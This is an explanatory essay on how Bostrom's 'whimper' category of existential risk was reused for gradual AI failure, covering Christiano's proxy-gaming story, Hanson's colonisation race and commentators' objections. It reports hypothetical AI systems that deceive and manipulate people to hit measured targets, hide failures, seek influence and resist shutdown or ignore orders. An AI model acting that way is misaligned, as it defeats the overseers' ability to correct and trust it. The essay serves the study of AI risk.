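# How the "whimper" category of existential risk was reused for gradual AI failure

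## The 2002 typology and the terms used for AI failure

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It sorts such risks into four categories: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), uses the same word for a future in which people gradually lose any real ability to steer their society as AI systems become better at steering it. Other writers have since given related accounts of gradual failure.

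### Existential risk and its four categories

Bostrom defined existential risks using a grid that classifies risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or the whole world) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

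"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence in prison also qualifies, because it permanently ends the kind of life the person hoped to lead. The test is whether recovery is possible. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but still endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Conversely, a future without starvation or war can be an existential disaster if it falls far enough short of what was possible and can never catch up. Philosophers still debate how to state this precisely. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost potential with those based on lost expected value.

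The four categories also depend on the term "posthumanity", or "posthuman civilisation". Bostrom used it to mean a society that humans might one day become, made up of beings enhanced by technology to have much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. He counted the chance of reaching posthumanity as part of humanity's potential, so in his scheme never reaching it is itself a disaster.

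- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. A nuclear war that left no survivors would be one.
- A crunch leaves human life going in some form but permanently closes the road to posthumanity. A world government hostile to technology, with surveillance good enough to defeat any revolt, could bring one about.
- In a shriek some form of posthumanity does arrive, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined a human mind copied onto a computer, which improves itself until nobody can compete with it and then arranges the world to its own taste.
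- In a whimper a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition that favours beings who spend nothing on what we care about.

Bostrom's "whimper" category differs from the everyday sense of the word. A whimper need not be quiet. His other example is conquest by hostile aliens, which he put in this category because our descendants would by then occupy so much space that conquering them would take a long time. Some slow endings are also excluded. If civilisation lasts until the universe runs out of usable resources, humanity will have realised a good part of its potential, and Bostrom did not count that as an existential risk. The decline also has to start from posthumanity. If present-day society slid slowly into a permanent rut, that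 would be a crunch.

The original typology included AI, but mostly outside the whimper category. The bangs include a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In a footnote to the list of crunches, Bostrom doubts whether a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely could count as "a whimper". The word is probably a slip for "crunch", because he reasons that the machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, which is a condition on crunches. Machine intelligences do appear in the evolutionary whimper, but as a competing population in which no single machine is to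 blame.

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, gave the shrieks "substantial" probability and called the evolutionary whimper a serious concern for long-term strategy. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He presented these estimates as subjective.

### Where the names came from

In a footnote, Bostrom attributed his terminology to the ending of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and to the title of *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*, a 1995 book by the philosopher of physics John Earman.

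Earman's book is about the strange things that Einstein's general theory of relativity permits, not human extinction. In a review of the book, Callender (1998) mentioned singularities (roughly, places where spacetime breaks down) and time travel among them. Cosmologists were already using "whimper" in the 1970s as a technical term for a singularity where density and other physical quantities stay well behaved, unlike a big bang, where density and temperature become infinite. Earman's title contains all four of Bostrom's names, only two of which are in Eliot.

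Bostrom borrowed the names from physics but not their physical meanings. Because this borrowing is the first recorded step in the category's history, it is a reason for caution about reading too much into later uses of the same word.

### What happened to the names

At least some popular writers adopted the names. Moore (2016), in an article for the website Clearer Thinking, explained all four to general readers, with examples of each and a reference to Eliot. His account of whimpers is milder than Bostrom's. He called them "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios" and wrote that Bostrom was ambivalent about whether they belonged on the list, since using up a galaxy's resources after millions of years of expansion would be a fairly desirable way to end. But Bostrom had excluded that ending from the category. Moore did convey the main idea, that people might stop making art,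 relaxing or doing things for emotional reasons and devote themselves entirely to economically productive activity and space colonisation.

Before Moore wrote, Bostrom (2013) had already replaced the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* with what he called an improved classification, which has four new classes and none of the old names. It uses "technological maturity" in place of posthumanity, meaning capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. The paper uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, and a civilisation of sufficiently powerful machines would count as technologically mature.

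Bostrom did not say which old category went where. The table matches them by the examples that the two papers share.

| Class in 2013 | Meaning | Closest match in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunches |
| Flawed realisation, unconsummated | Humanity reaches maturity but never puts it to good use | Shrieks |
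| Flawed realisation, ephemeral | Humanity uses mature technology well at first, but in a state doomed to degenerate | Whimpers: evolutionary competition, the race to colonise space |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them | Whimpers: hostile aliens |

Bostrom later split the whimper category into ephemeral realisation and subsequent ruination. In an ephemeral realisation, the decline is already built in when humanity reaches maturity. Bostrom's example is a humanity that splinters into competing factions after missing what may have been its last good chance to form a singleton, a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a world government. Without global coordination, processes such as undesirable evolutionary and economic competition in a large population of machine intelligences could then wear down its prospects.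 In subsequent ruination, humanity's starting position is sound but something else goes wrong. Bostrom saw no practical need to worry about this second class, just as in 2002 he had been content to leave the threat from aliens to future generations.

Both schemes rest partly on value judgements. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In 2013 he applied the point to whole classes, saying that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but that calling a future a flawed realisation requires judging that it contains only a small part of the value it could have had. His example is machines that replace biological intelligence and build a very wealthy civilisation but have no conscious experience. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on what one thinks matters. Calling any scenario a whimper requires this kind of judgement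 under either scheme.

Although newer names had replaced those from 2002, the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, still listed Bostrom's risks under the old names in 2025 in its wiki entry on existential risk.

### Three terms from the AI debate

Christiano presented his 2019 scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person or body it serves wants. Such a system can still be incompetent or serve someone with terrible aims. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai listed other ways for AI to go wrong, including one in which groups of people colonise the universe with the help of their AIs and each group builds its own utopia, some of them awful. Christiano replied that this was a different problem and not one of intent alignment as such.

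In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" far more broadly, to mean the degree to which an AI system, or a whole economy or state, satisfies what humans want. Software can have intent alignment while the institution using it is misaligned in this broader sense. For example, a tax office might run on software that faithfully does what the office wants, even though the office has stopped serving the public.

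Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability, and its speed affects which failures are plausible. Christiano assumed AI would already be in fairly broad use across society when things went wrong. A faster takeoff makes that less likely, and with a fast enough one he expected something closer to the stereotype he was arguing against, in which one powerful system takes its creators by surprise. He also said he was scared even if the process took several years. Takeoff speed is separate from how quickly people lose their influence, although a fast takeoff leaves less time for any gradual loss.

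In a "multipolar" world, many powerful actors use AI and none dominates; in a "unipolar" world, one does. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), includes a small table that combines this distinction with takeoff speed. Critch told both slow and fast stories, all of them multipolar, and asked readers not to dwell on the speed. A multipolar world has no singleton, which is also the condition under which Bostrom feared the evolutionary whimper.

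### The four texts

- March 2002: Bostrom defines existential risk and makes the whimper one of its four categories.
- 17 March 2019: Christiano describes a slow failure in which society comes to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and calls it "going out with a whimper".
- 31 March 2021: Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person, company or machine is the cause.
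- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any coordinated takeover.

Christiano's post names neither Bostrom nor Eliot, and its other half is labelled "going out with a bang", so both phrases could have come directly from Eliot's poem. Conversely, an author could describe Bostrom's category closely without using his word for it. The question is whether the three later texts revive the 2002 category or share only a famous line of verse with Bostrom.

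## Bostrom's evolutionary whimper

Whether later authors revived Bostrom's 2002 category depends on how he defined it. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value, and Bostrom measured that loss against what the civilisation could have achieved. A civilisation with far more art, friendship and happiness than exists today could still be a whimper if it had given up the chance of vastly more.

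The same comparison explains why eventually running out of the universe's resources does not count. As far as anyone knows, our descendants could reach only a finite part of the universe, so Bostrom thought running out might be the best ending we can hope for.

Bostrom named two whimpers that he thought had significant probability. In the first, hostile aliens slowly conquer us, or their physics experiments upset the vacuum of space and slowly destroy us. The case for the category depends on the second, in which evolution erodes our potential or even our core values.

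### From fast copying to "hobbyists"

Bostrom set out the evolutionary argument in an appendix as a chain of eleven links, which he described as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gave a fuller version, a draft of which had circulated in May 2001.

The argument starts from the point that evolution's path on Earth from simple replicators to human beings does not show that it tends towards better things, because only a planet where this happened would have anyone on it to notice. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would still find themselves on one of the others, looking back on a record of success. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, it would not follow that the next stage will be good.

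Bostrom argued that humans are still evolving, but too slowly for us to see, mainly because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads (human minds transferred to computers) and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, given the resources, and could predict which traits were going to lose out and change themselves in advance. In the companion paper, Bostrom suggested that a population of uploads might double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall close to subsistence. He thought the prosperity of the last two centuries depended on people reproducing slowly and on most of them not wanting as many children as possible, and that technology could remove both conditions.

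The fifth and central link is that what we value may not be what is most productive in a posthuman economy. Bostrom called agents "hobbyists" if they devote some of their resources to anything other than the most productive activities. Hobbyists are at a disadvantage when they compete with agents who devote everything to productive work. Play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful, and we happen to value it too. But the useful activities of the future may not be ones we value, and they may not involve any consciousness at all.

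The companion paper describes two ways this could turn out. In the first, uploads begin to buy abilities they used to have themselves, such as arithmetic, then language, and eventually making decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to keep their own faculties are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. If the most efficient combinations of mental modules are not conscious, the result is an extremely wealthy society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be that the machines replacing biological humans had no experiences, not the replacement itself. In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but the fittest way of life is endless, repetitive drudgery, without humour, love, games or art.

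Bostrom wrote that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution will go this way by default, and that he aimed to undermine confidence that it will go well.

### The two senses of "outcompeted"

Links six to eight deal with what it means for hobbyists to lose. They lose in the relative sense if their share of all resources keeps shrinking, although they may keep getting richer. They lose in the absolute sense if their own holdings shrink until they die out.

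An example with invented growth rates shows how much these differ. Suppose hobbyists start with 90 units of wealth and pure competitors with 10. The hobbyists spend part of their income on music and games, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while the competitors' wealth grows by 3%. The last column of the table also assumes that the competitors take 3% of the hobbyists' wealth every year.

| Year | Hobbyists' share, property safe | Hobbyists' wealth, property safe | Hobbyists' wealth, 3% taken each year |
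|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 225 | 50% | about 7,700 | about 8 |
| 500 | 6% | about 1.8 million | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | about 36 billion | about 0.002 |

After a thousand years, the hobbyists have practically ceased to exist unless their property is safe, in which case they are 400 million times richer but own only about 1/1,900 of everything.

Bostrom thought that if property rights were almost perfectly enforced over cosmic distances, hobbyists would lose only in relative terms. In 2002 he wrote that this "may or may not" be a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. Without such enforcement, he thought we would have to fear the hobbyists' extinction.

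By 2004 Bostrom was firmer about the relative case, calling it a disaster even if the hobbyists survived in undiminished numbers, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served more meaningful purposes. But in the same paper he allowed that agents with no interest in the good life could be a benefit overall if they made the total stock of resources larger. These statements are compatible. The hobbyists lose little from a shrinking share if the competitors create wealth that would not otherwise exist, but they lose most of what they could have had if the competitors get to a finite stock of resources first. No real economy could grow 400 million times over without running into such limits, so the second case looks more likely over a long enough period.

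### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton would do

The ninth link is Bostrom's proposed remedy, which he called directed evolution. Society would change the conditions of competition to favour hobbyists, for instance by taxing everyone else. In the example above, an annual tax of just under 1% on the competitors' wealth would cut their growth to 2% and remove their advantage.

The tenth link is that one society cannot do this alone. If a neighbouring society does not levy the tax, its wealth keeps growing by 3% a year, and the original problem returns as a competition between societies. The society that protects its hobbyists falls behind, and it may drop the policy well before anyone defeats it, because it can foresee the defeat.

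Bostrom therefore concluded that the only remedy may be a singleton, which has no outside competitors and so does not have to be maximally productive. In the eleventh and last link, he left open whether a singleton will ever form and noted that one could contain a wide variety of groups and individuals. His examples in 2002 were a democratic world government and a "friendly superintelligence". In the companion paper, he added a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement.

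In Bostrom's 2002 account of the whimper, AI is both a competitor and a possible rescuer. He classed badly programmed superintelligence with the bangs and shrieks. He also argued for developing superintelligence early because it would help reduce other risks.

The companion paper considers two less drastic alternatives and rejects both. One is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Good error correction could stop random copying mistakes, but minds also change through learning, enhancement and recombination, and preventing those changes might require a completely static society. In any case, some people alive today would happily give up their leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could.

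The other alternative is to leave it to the market, on the grounds that people who value a good life will pay for one. Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt. Powerful competitors might rob the hobbyists, openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. The hobbyists' own values might drift over very long periods. And the survival of hobbyists into the distant future is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A million people might want it and still each spend their money on something else, because no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

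### Hanson's colonisation race

Bostrom also pointed to a related scenario of competition for territory in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonists spreading between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while, then launches "seeds" to found new ones. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.

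After enough time, the colonists at the front of the wave will be those whose way of life moves them forward fastest, whatever their ancestors wanted. If each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one, on average, to survive the journey, then each colony founds N/A new ones. If N/A were above 1 at the front, some colonists could give up part of that growth for speed, by leaving each oasis sooner or building faster seeds, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This stops only when N/A has fallen to 1, which leaves little surplus to trade for speed or use for anything else. The colonists at the front therefore maximise x/T, the distance between stops divided by the time from one landing to the next, subject to N/A being at least 1.

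A colony at the front might therefore launch a million seeds and expect one to succeed. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He concluded that such a wave could already have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as it does. He was investigating that possibility rather than issuing a warning.

The model gives Bostrom a case in which property rights fail for a physical reason. A claim to an empty star system is hard to enforce against someone approaching at a large fraction of the speed of light. Even if hobbyists' existing property were completely safe, they would lose the unclaimed resources, which make up most of the total.

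### Why a remote outcome mattered at once

Bostrom accepted that an evolutionary whimper might take a long time, but he still thought it should be a "weighty concern" for long-term strategy, because near-term choices might put civilisation on a track that leads there inevitably. Stopping the evolutionary process or a colonisation race could be difficult or impossible once it had begun, so the only feasible way to avoid the outcome might be to prevent it from starting. He therefore thought security policy should gradually move from national strength towards an integrated international system.

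The 2002 paper says little about why the process would be hard to stop. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a non-technical account of his model, Hanson (2008) gave a reason that applies to colonisation. While the region around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and everyone has much the same technology, expeditions from the centre can no longer catch up, because the front is already moving at close to the speed of light, so any coordination has to be in place before then.

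Bostrom noted in the companion paper that the "long run" might be quite short for uploads, because they can reproduce quickly.

### Objections to the evolutionary argument

Many activities that seem useless are useful because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and art or humour might work in a similar way among posthumans. Bostrom discussed this possibility and gave three reasons not to count on it. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, which uploads would not need to do. Advanced beings might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank today would rather see a customer's accounts than an expensive watch. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed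 great quantities of wealth. These reasons show that signalling does not guarantee the survival of valuable activities, which is enough for his argument, though they do not show that those activities will disappear.

He also raised a more serious difficulty for the word "irrevocably". Unlike animals competing for the same food, posthumans could sign treaties, and they might be able to bind themselves permanently by technical means. In a general war over resources, there would probably be hobbyists and ruthless competitors on every side, and some hobbyists might join the winning alliance on terms that protected them forever. Bostrom answered that such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and risky route, and that it would be better to build one directly. That is a good reason to prefer early coordination, but it also means that the process might be stopped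 late, after much waste, which is a weaker claim than the one he suggested in 2002.

Another reply is that hobbyists could wait, competing as hard as anyone else until they were safe from rivals and only then spending their resources on what they care about. Assadi discusses this reply in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and notes that Christiano developed a version of it in 2013, six years before his own account of AI failure. It fits Hanson's model fairly well. A probe that already carries the plans for an entire economy could also carry an instruction to build something worthwhile at the end, without slowing down much. Hanson found that selection works only weakly against colonists who leave a few settlers behind, and that these settlers could make the regions behind the front "lively and full". He added that it is hard to predict what the settlers would be like.

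Waiting works only if the hobbyists' values survive the wait and defence eventually becomes much easier than attack. Assadi thought the second condition was possible but uncertain. One reason it might be met is that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, argues that even if people with our values ended up with most of the influence, it is unclear whether they would make the future go well.

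Hanson's result also depends on selection acting over many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a study of fast settlement, points out that his colonists travel in short hops. If probes can cross very long distances in one journey, there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies. Wei Dai raised another doubt in a March 1998 email exchange with Hanson, asking whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that one would have to work out a model to see. The hobbyists' survival depends on property rights and coordination among colonies, which Hanson named in his paper as matters for future work.

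Hanson declined to praise or criticise the world he described, though he wrote that people with hard lives at the frontier could still find value, nobility and happiness in them. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. His colonists are poor and hurried but may well be conscious, so his scenario is a less clear case of a whimper than Bostrom's society of unconscious modules. Whether it is a whimper at all depends on how much better the alternatives were.

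Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for any future in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory and foraging almost disappeared. He lists three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. For example, if each had a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones had failed, the minimum would be 12.5%.

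Bostrom defined a singleton broadly enough to include stable alliances and even moral codes, so strong coordination could count as one. Defensive advantage is a real alternative, because people who cannot be conquered do not need to coordinate with anyone. However, it protects only what they already hold and does not determine who gets the unclaimed stars.

The remedy is also dangerous. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he had already warned in the companion paper that creating one might raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi shares this worry and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind because it would have no rivals. Freedom from competition would allow a good singleton to protect its hobbyists, but in Bostrom's typology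 a bad one could use the same freedom to bring about a crunch or a shriek.

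## Christiano's 2019 story of institutions that pursue what can be measured

Bostrom's evolutionary whimper requires a posthuman population that copies itself quickly and competes for resources. Christiano's slow failure instead starts with companies, police forces and parliaments much like today's, which adopt machine learning because it works. Christiano noted in *What failure looks like* that none of the concerns behind the story were new.

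### Why measurable goals get ahead

Christiano began with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and repeat the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote cannot use trial and error, because no result will soon show whether the help was any good. They need to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

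Trial and error already favours the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens this bias because it can search through far more strategies than any campaign manager could test. When a commenter asked why AI should make an old problem worse, Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques for trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not have this bias, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

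Christiano expected that people would still care about things they could not measure, so they would choose measurable proxies and direct AI at those. He thought pursuing the proxies would serve people's real goals for a time and then stop doing so. He gave four examples.

| Institution | Proxy | What pursuing it eventually involves |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit, as a measure of value to consumers | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
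| Investors | Their own impression that their money is changing the world | Advisers who manipulate them into thinking so |
| Law enforcement | Few complaints and a high reported sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints, coercing citizens |
| Legislation | The appearance of solving problems and helping constituents | Undermining people's ability to notice problems |

In this story, the familiar problem with targets leads to permanent loss because attempts to repair it eventually fail. For a while, people can spot the failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the whole system becomes more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for human reasoning, so repair also has to proceed by trial and error, with success measured by another proxy. In the end, millions of automated systems resist large-scale reform because it would set back their simple goals.

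### A police force from start to end

Christiano discussed law enforcement in only two sentences and did not spell out the stages. Suppose a city wants less crime. It cannot observe every crime, so it counts complaints, asks residents how safe they feel, and has AI systems improve those figures. Crime falls at first, because preventing burglaries is one way to reduce complaints about burglary. Once the easiest methods of prevention run out, discouraging complaints becomes an easier way to improve the figures than preventing more crime.

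A newspaper finds out, and the city adds an independent survey of victims. This helps until the systems find ways to influence the survey too. By now the city needs AI to design and run its checks, and it judges that AI by whether there are fewer scandals. In Christiano's end state, every figure the city collects looks excellent, and the police maintain a false sense of security by concealing their failures and manipulating the public.

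Police officers have done some of this without AI. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) described CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, and which affects promotion and pay. By his account, which relies on a podcast, cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to leave crimes out of the records and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Because other successful policies began at the same time, Clarke thought it plausible that the pressure to meet targets had left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. The figures show only that the records exaggerated a large fall in crime.

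### What "going out with a whimper" refers to

Christiano thought there might be no clear point when people agree that things have gone wrong. For a while, people really would be getting richer. The forces taking control away from them would look much like corporate lobbying, or like officials who serve themselves instead of the public. Educated people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' implicit aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many others would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to change. A state that really slowed down would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

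Christiano used the phrase "going out with a whimper" for the result of this process. Human reasoning gradually loses the ability to compete with manipulation and deception that keep improving through trial and error. Human control over the levers of power weakens until people lose any real ability to influence where their society is going. By the time civilisation spreads through the stars, he wrote, our current values are one force among many and "not even a particularly strong one". Nobody has to die or become poor for this to happen. He explained elsewhere that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem was their shrinking share of influence over the future. Bostrom's hobbyists also lose in this relative sense when their property is safe.

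The sentence about the stars suggests a decline over centuries, and Christiano later called it the most misleading one in Part I. The researcher Carl Shulman had objected that readers were picturing a failure in which no robot army ever seizes control. Christiano replied that he expected such an army to matter little at first. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. But he agreed that robots would then take over, perhaps about a year later.

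Christiano expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a period of explosive growth, so the events of Part I might take very little calendar time. If someone has built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire output, by 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He focused on the earlier period because he thought it contained the last chances to avoid disaster. "Slow" in his story therefore means mainly that no single event decides the outcome, and the process could still be quick.

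### The contrast with Part II

In Part II, some AI systems seek influence instead of pursuing the proxy. Developers search through a vast number of possible systems and keep the ones that perform well. An influence-seeking system would perform well too, because doing so would get it more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often such systems would turn up, but he found it very plausible that they would by default.

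The AI systems would behave well until society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano called a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause the first failures, which would then spread. Afterwards people would face powerful systems that they could not get rid of. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", although he allowed for a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and it is ignored.

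The two parts overlap. Influence-seeking systems arise in the world Part I describes and can quickly make it much worse. Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. If a city's police system suddenly starts seizing resources and resisting attempts to shut it down, either explanation could be right. He later described catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking", and thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

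Christiano thought the basic problems would be the same in a fast takeoff but would occur within an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Police forces and legislatures would hardly have time to adopt the systems, let alone to try to reform them and fail.

### Three objections from 2019

Nine months after Christiano's post, Grue_Slinky, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, raised three objections to Part I of the post in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019).

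One was historical. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky took this to be the usual pattern, in which people apply a new tool too widely, notice where it fails and stop.

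Commenters replied that Dantzig's computer could only make recommendations, whereas Part I concerns systems that act with some autonomy. It also concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy (one commenter suggested over 90%), which has no good historical precedent. Dantzig could also see at a glance that the answer was absurd, an ability that people gradually lose in Christiano's story.

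Grue_Slinky also saw no evidence that Part I had begun, although machine learning was already in wide use. One reply was that AI's economic role was still minor, and that the arguments over biased algorithms were an early sign, since nobody can properly measure fairness. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms get more clicks by making users' opinions more extreme and so easier to predict. Under Christiano's original post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked whether Part I was a prediction or a description of what was already happening. The story probably does not specify well enough what would count as evidence, since careful readers differed so much on whether the process had begun.

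The remaining objection was that Christiano had no good reason to single out measurement. Machine learning in 2019 was also weak at understanding causes and at tasks without huge datasets. It might improve microeconomics much faster than macroeconomics, for example, because a country's GDP supplies a few hundred data points at most. One could write a disaster story about each of these weaknesses. A commenter answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time, and that doing what people mean instead of what they measure was the problem most likely to remain unsolved, though the commenter expected AI to manage that too. This defence makes Part I depend on alignment being harder than the other problems.

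Readers in the discussion also pictured the outcome differently. One commenter imagined everyone alive leading a great life, with love and justice intact, while humanity lost more than 99% of the future's potential value because it no longer had any say over the rest of the universe. The commenter had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found the story convincing, but imagined everyday life being worse than it is now.

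### Clarke on why people might not recover

A slow failure that people can reverse is not an existential risk, and Christiano had said little about why they could not reverse this one. Clarke spent about 70 hours on the question and proposed five mechanisms:

- Short-term incentives: a company or police department that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it, even if all of them would be better off giving it up together.
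- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- Genuine ambiguity: defenders can point to figures that are improving, while critics may have only a vague sense that the world is not as good as it could be.
- Dependency: society can no longer function without the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
- Opposition: the systems themselves resist reform, because it would make their measured results worse in the short term.

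Incentives, capture and ambiguity explain why people might delay, but Clarke needed dependency and opposition to explain why the delay might become permanent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also thought dependency and opposition mattered most.

Clarke then looked for the mechanisms in history. Climate change shows the three causes of delay. Power companies that stop burning fossil fuels risk losing out to those that continue. Five oil companies had spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union since 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s. But the damage is permanent for physical reasons that have no parallel in Part I. The spread of agriculture, Assadi's example of an evolutionary future, shows dependency as well as incentives. After some generations, farmers could not have gone back to foraging, because there were too many of them to feed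 and they had lost the skills.

Clarke's closest parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had good reason to buy guns, because tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. The British also bought land very cheaply, including more than 30% of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once they were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had a large share of control over the country's future. Clarke described the place of Māori values since then in almost the same words Christiano had used for human values among the stars.

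Shah found the parallel surprisingly good. It fits the gradual beginning, in which each trade makes sense to the people who make it. However, the settlers were a rival group with its own aims from the start, and the later stages involved open force, so the case also resembles Part II. Clarke called his historical evidence far from decisive and suggested looking for cases in which the same mechanisms had not led to permanent loss. Without such cases, the three examples show that these mechanisms can lead to permanent loss, but not how often they do.

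Clarke also thought AI might be harder to correct than the police had been. Officers who falsified figures eventually got caught, partly because outsiders can understand human institutions fairly well, but machine-learning systems are hard to understand. Shah disagreed because researchers can inspect an AI system more easily than a human brain. He thought institutions may stay about as comprehensible as they are now if AI replaces people one at a time, but probably not if a single system replaces a whole institution.

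On how bad the permanent state would be, Clarke listed four possibilities:

- People slowly go extinct, as insects do today.
- They live without disease or ageing, but also without freedom, in addictive virtual worlds.
- They live better than now but can use only 1% of the resources within humanity's reach.
- They live well under proxies that, after many corrections, capture much of what they value.

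He thought Christiano meant the world with 1% of the resources but could not see why it was the most likely. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought none of the milder outcomes would last, because a powerful enough system that pursues almost any simple goal far enough leaves no room for people. He gave the example of a weather-predicting AI that freezes the Earth to make it predictable. If Hobson is right, Part I describes only a stage, perhaps lasting decades, on the way to extinction.

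### Whether Part I is about simple machines

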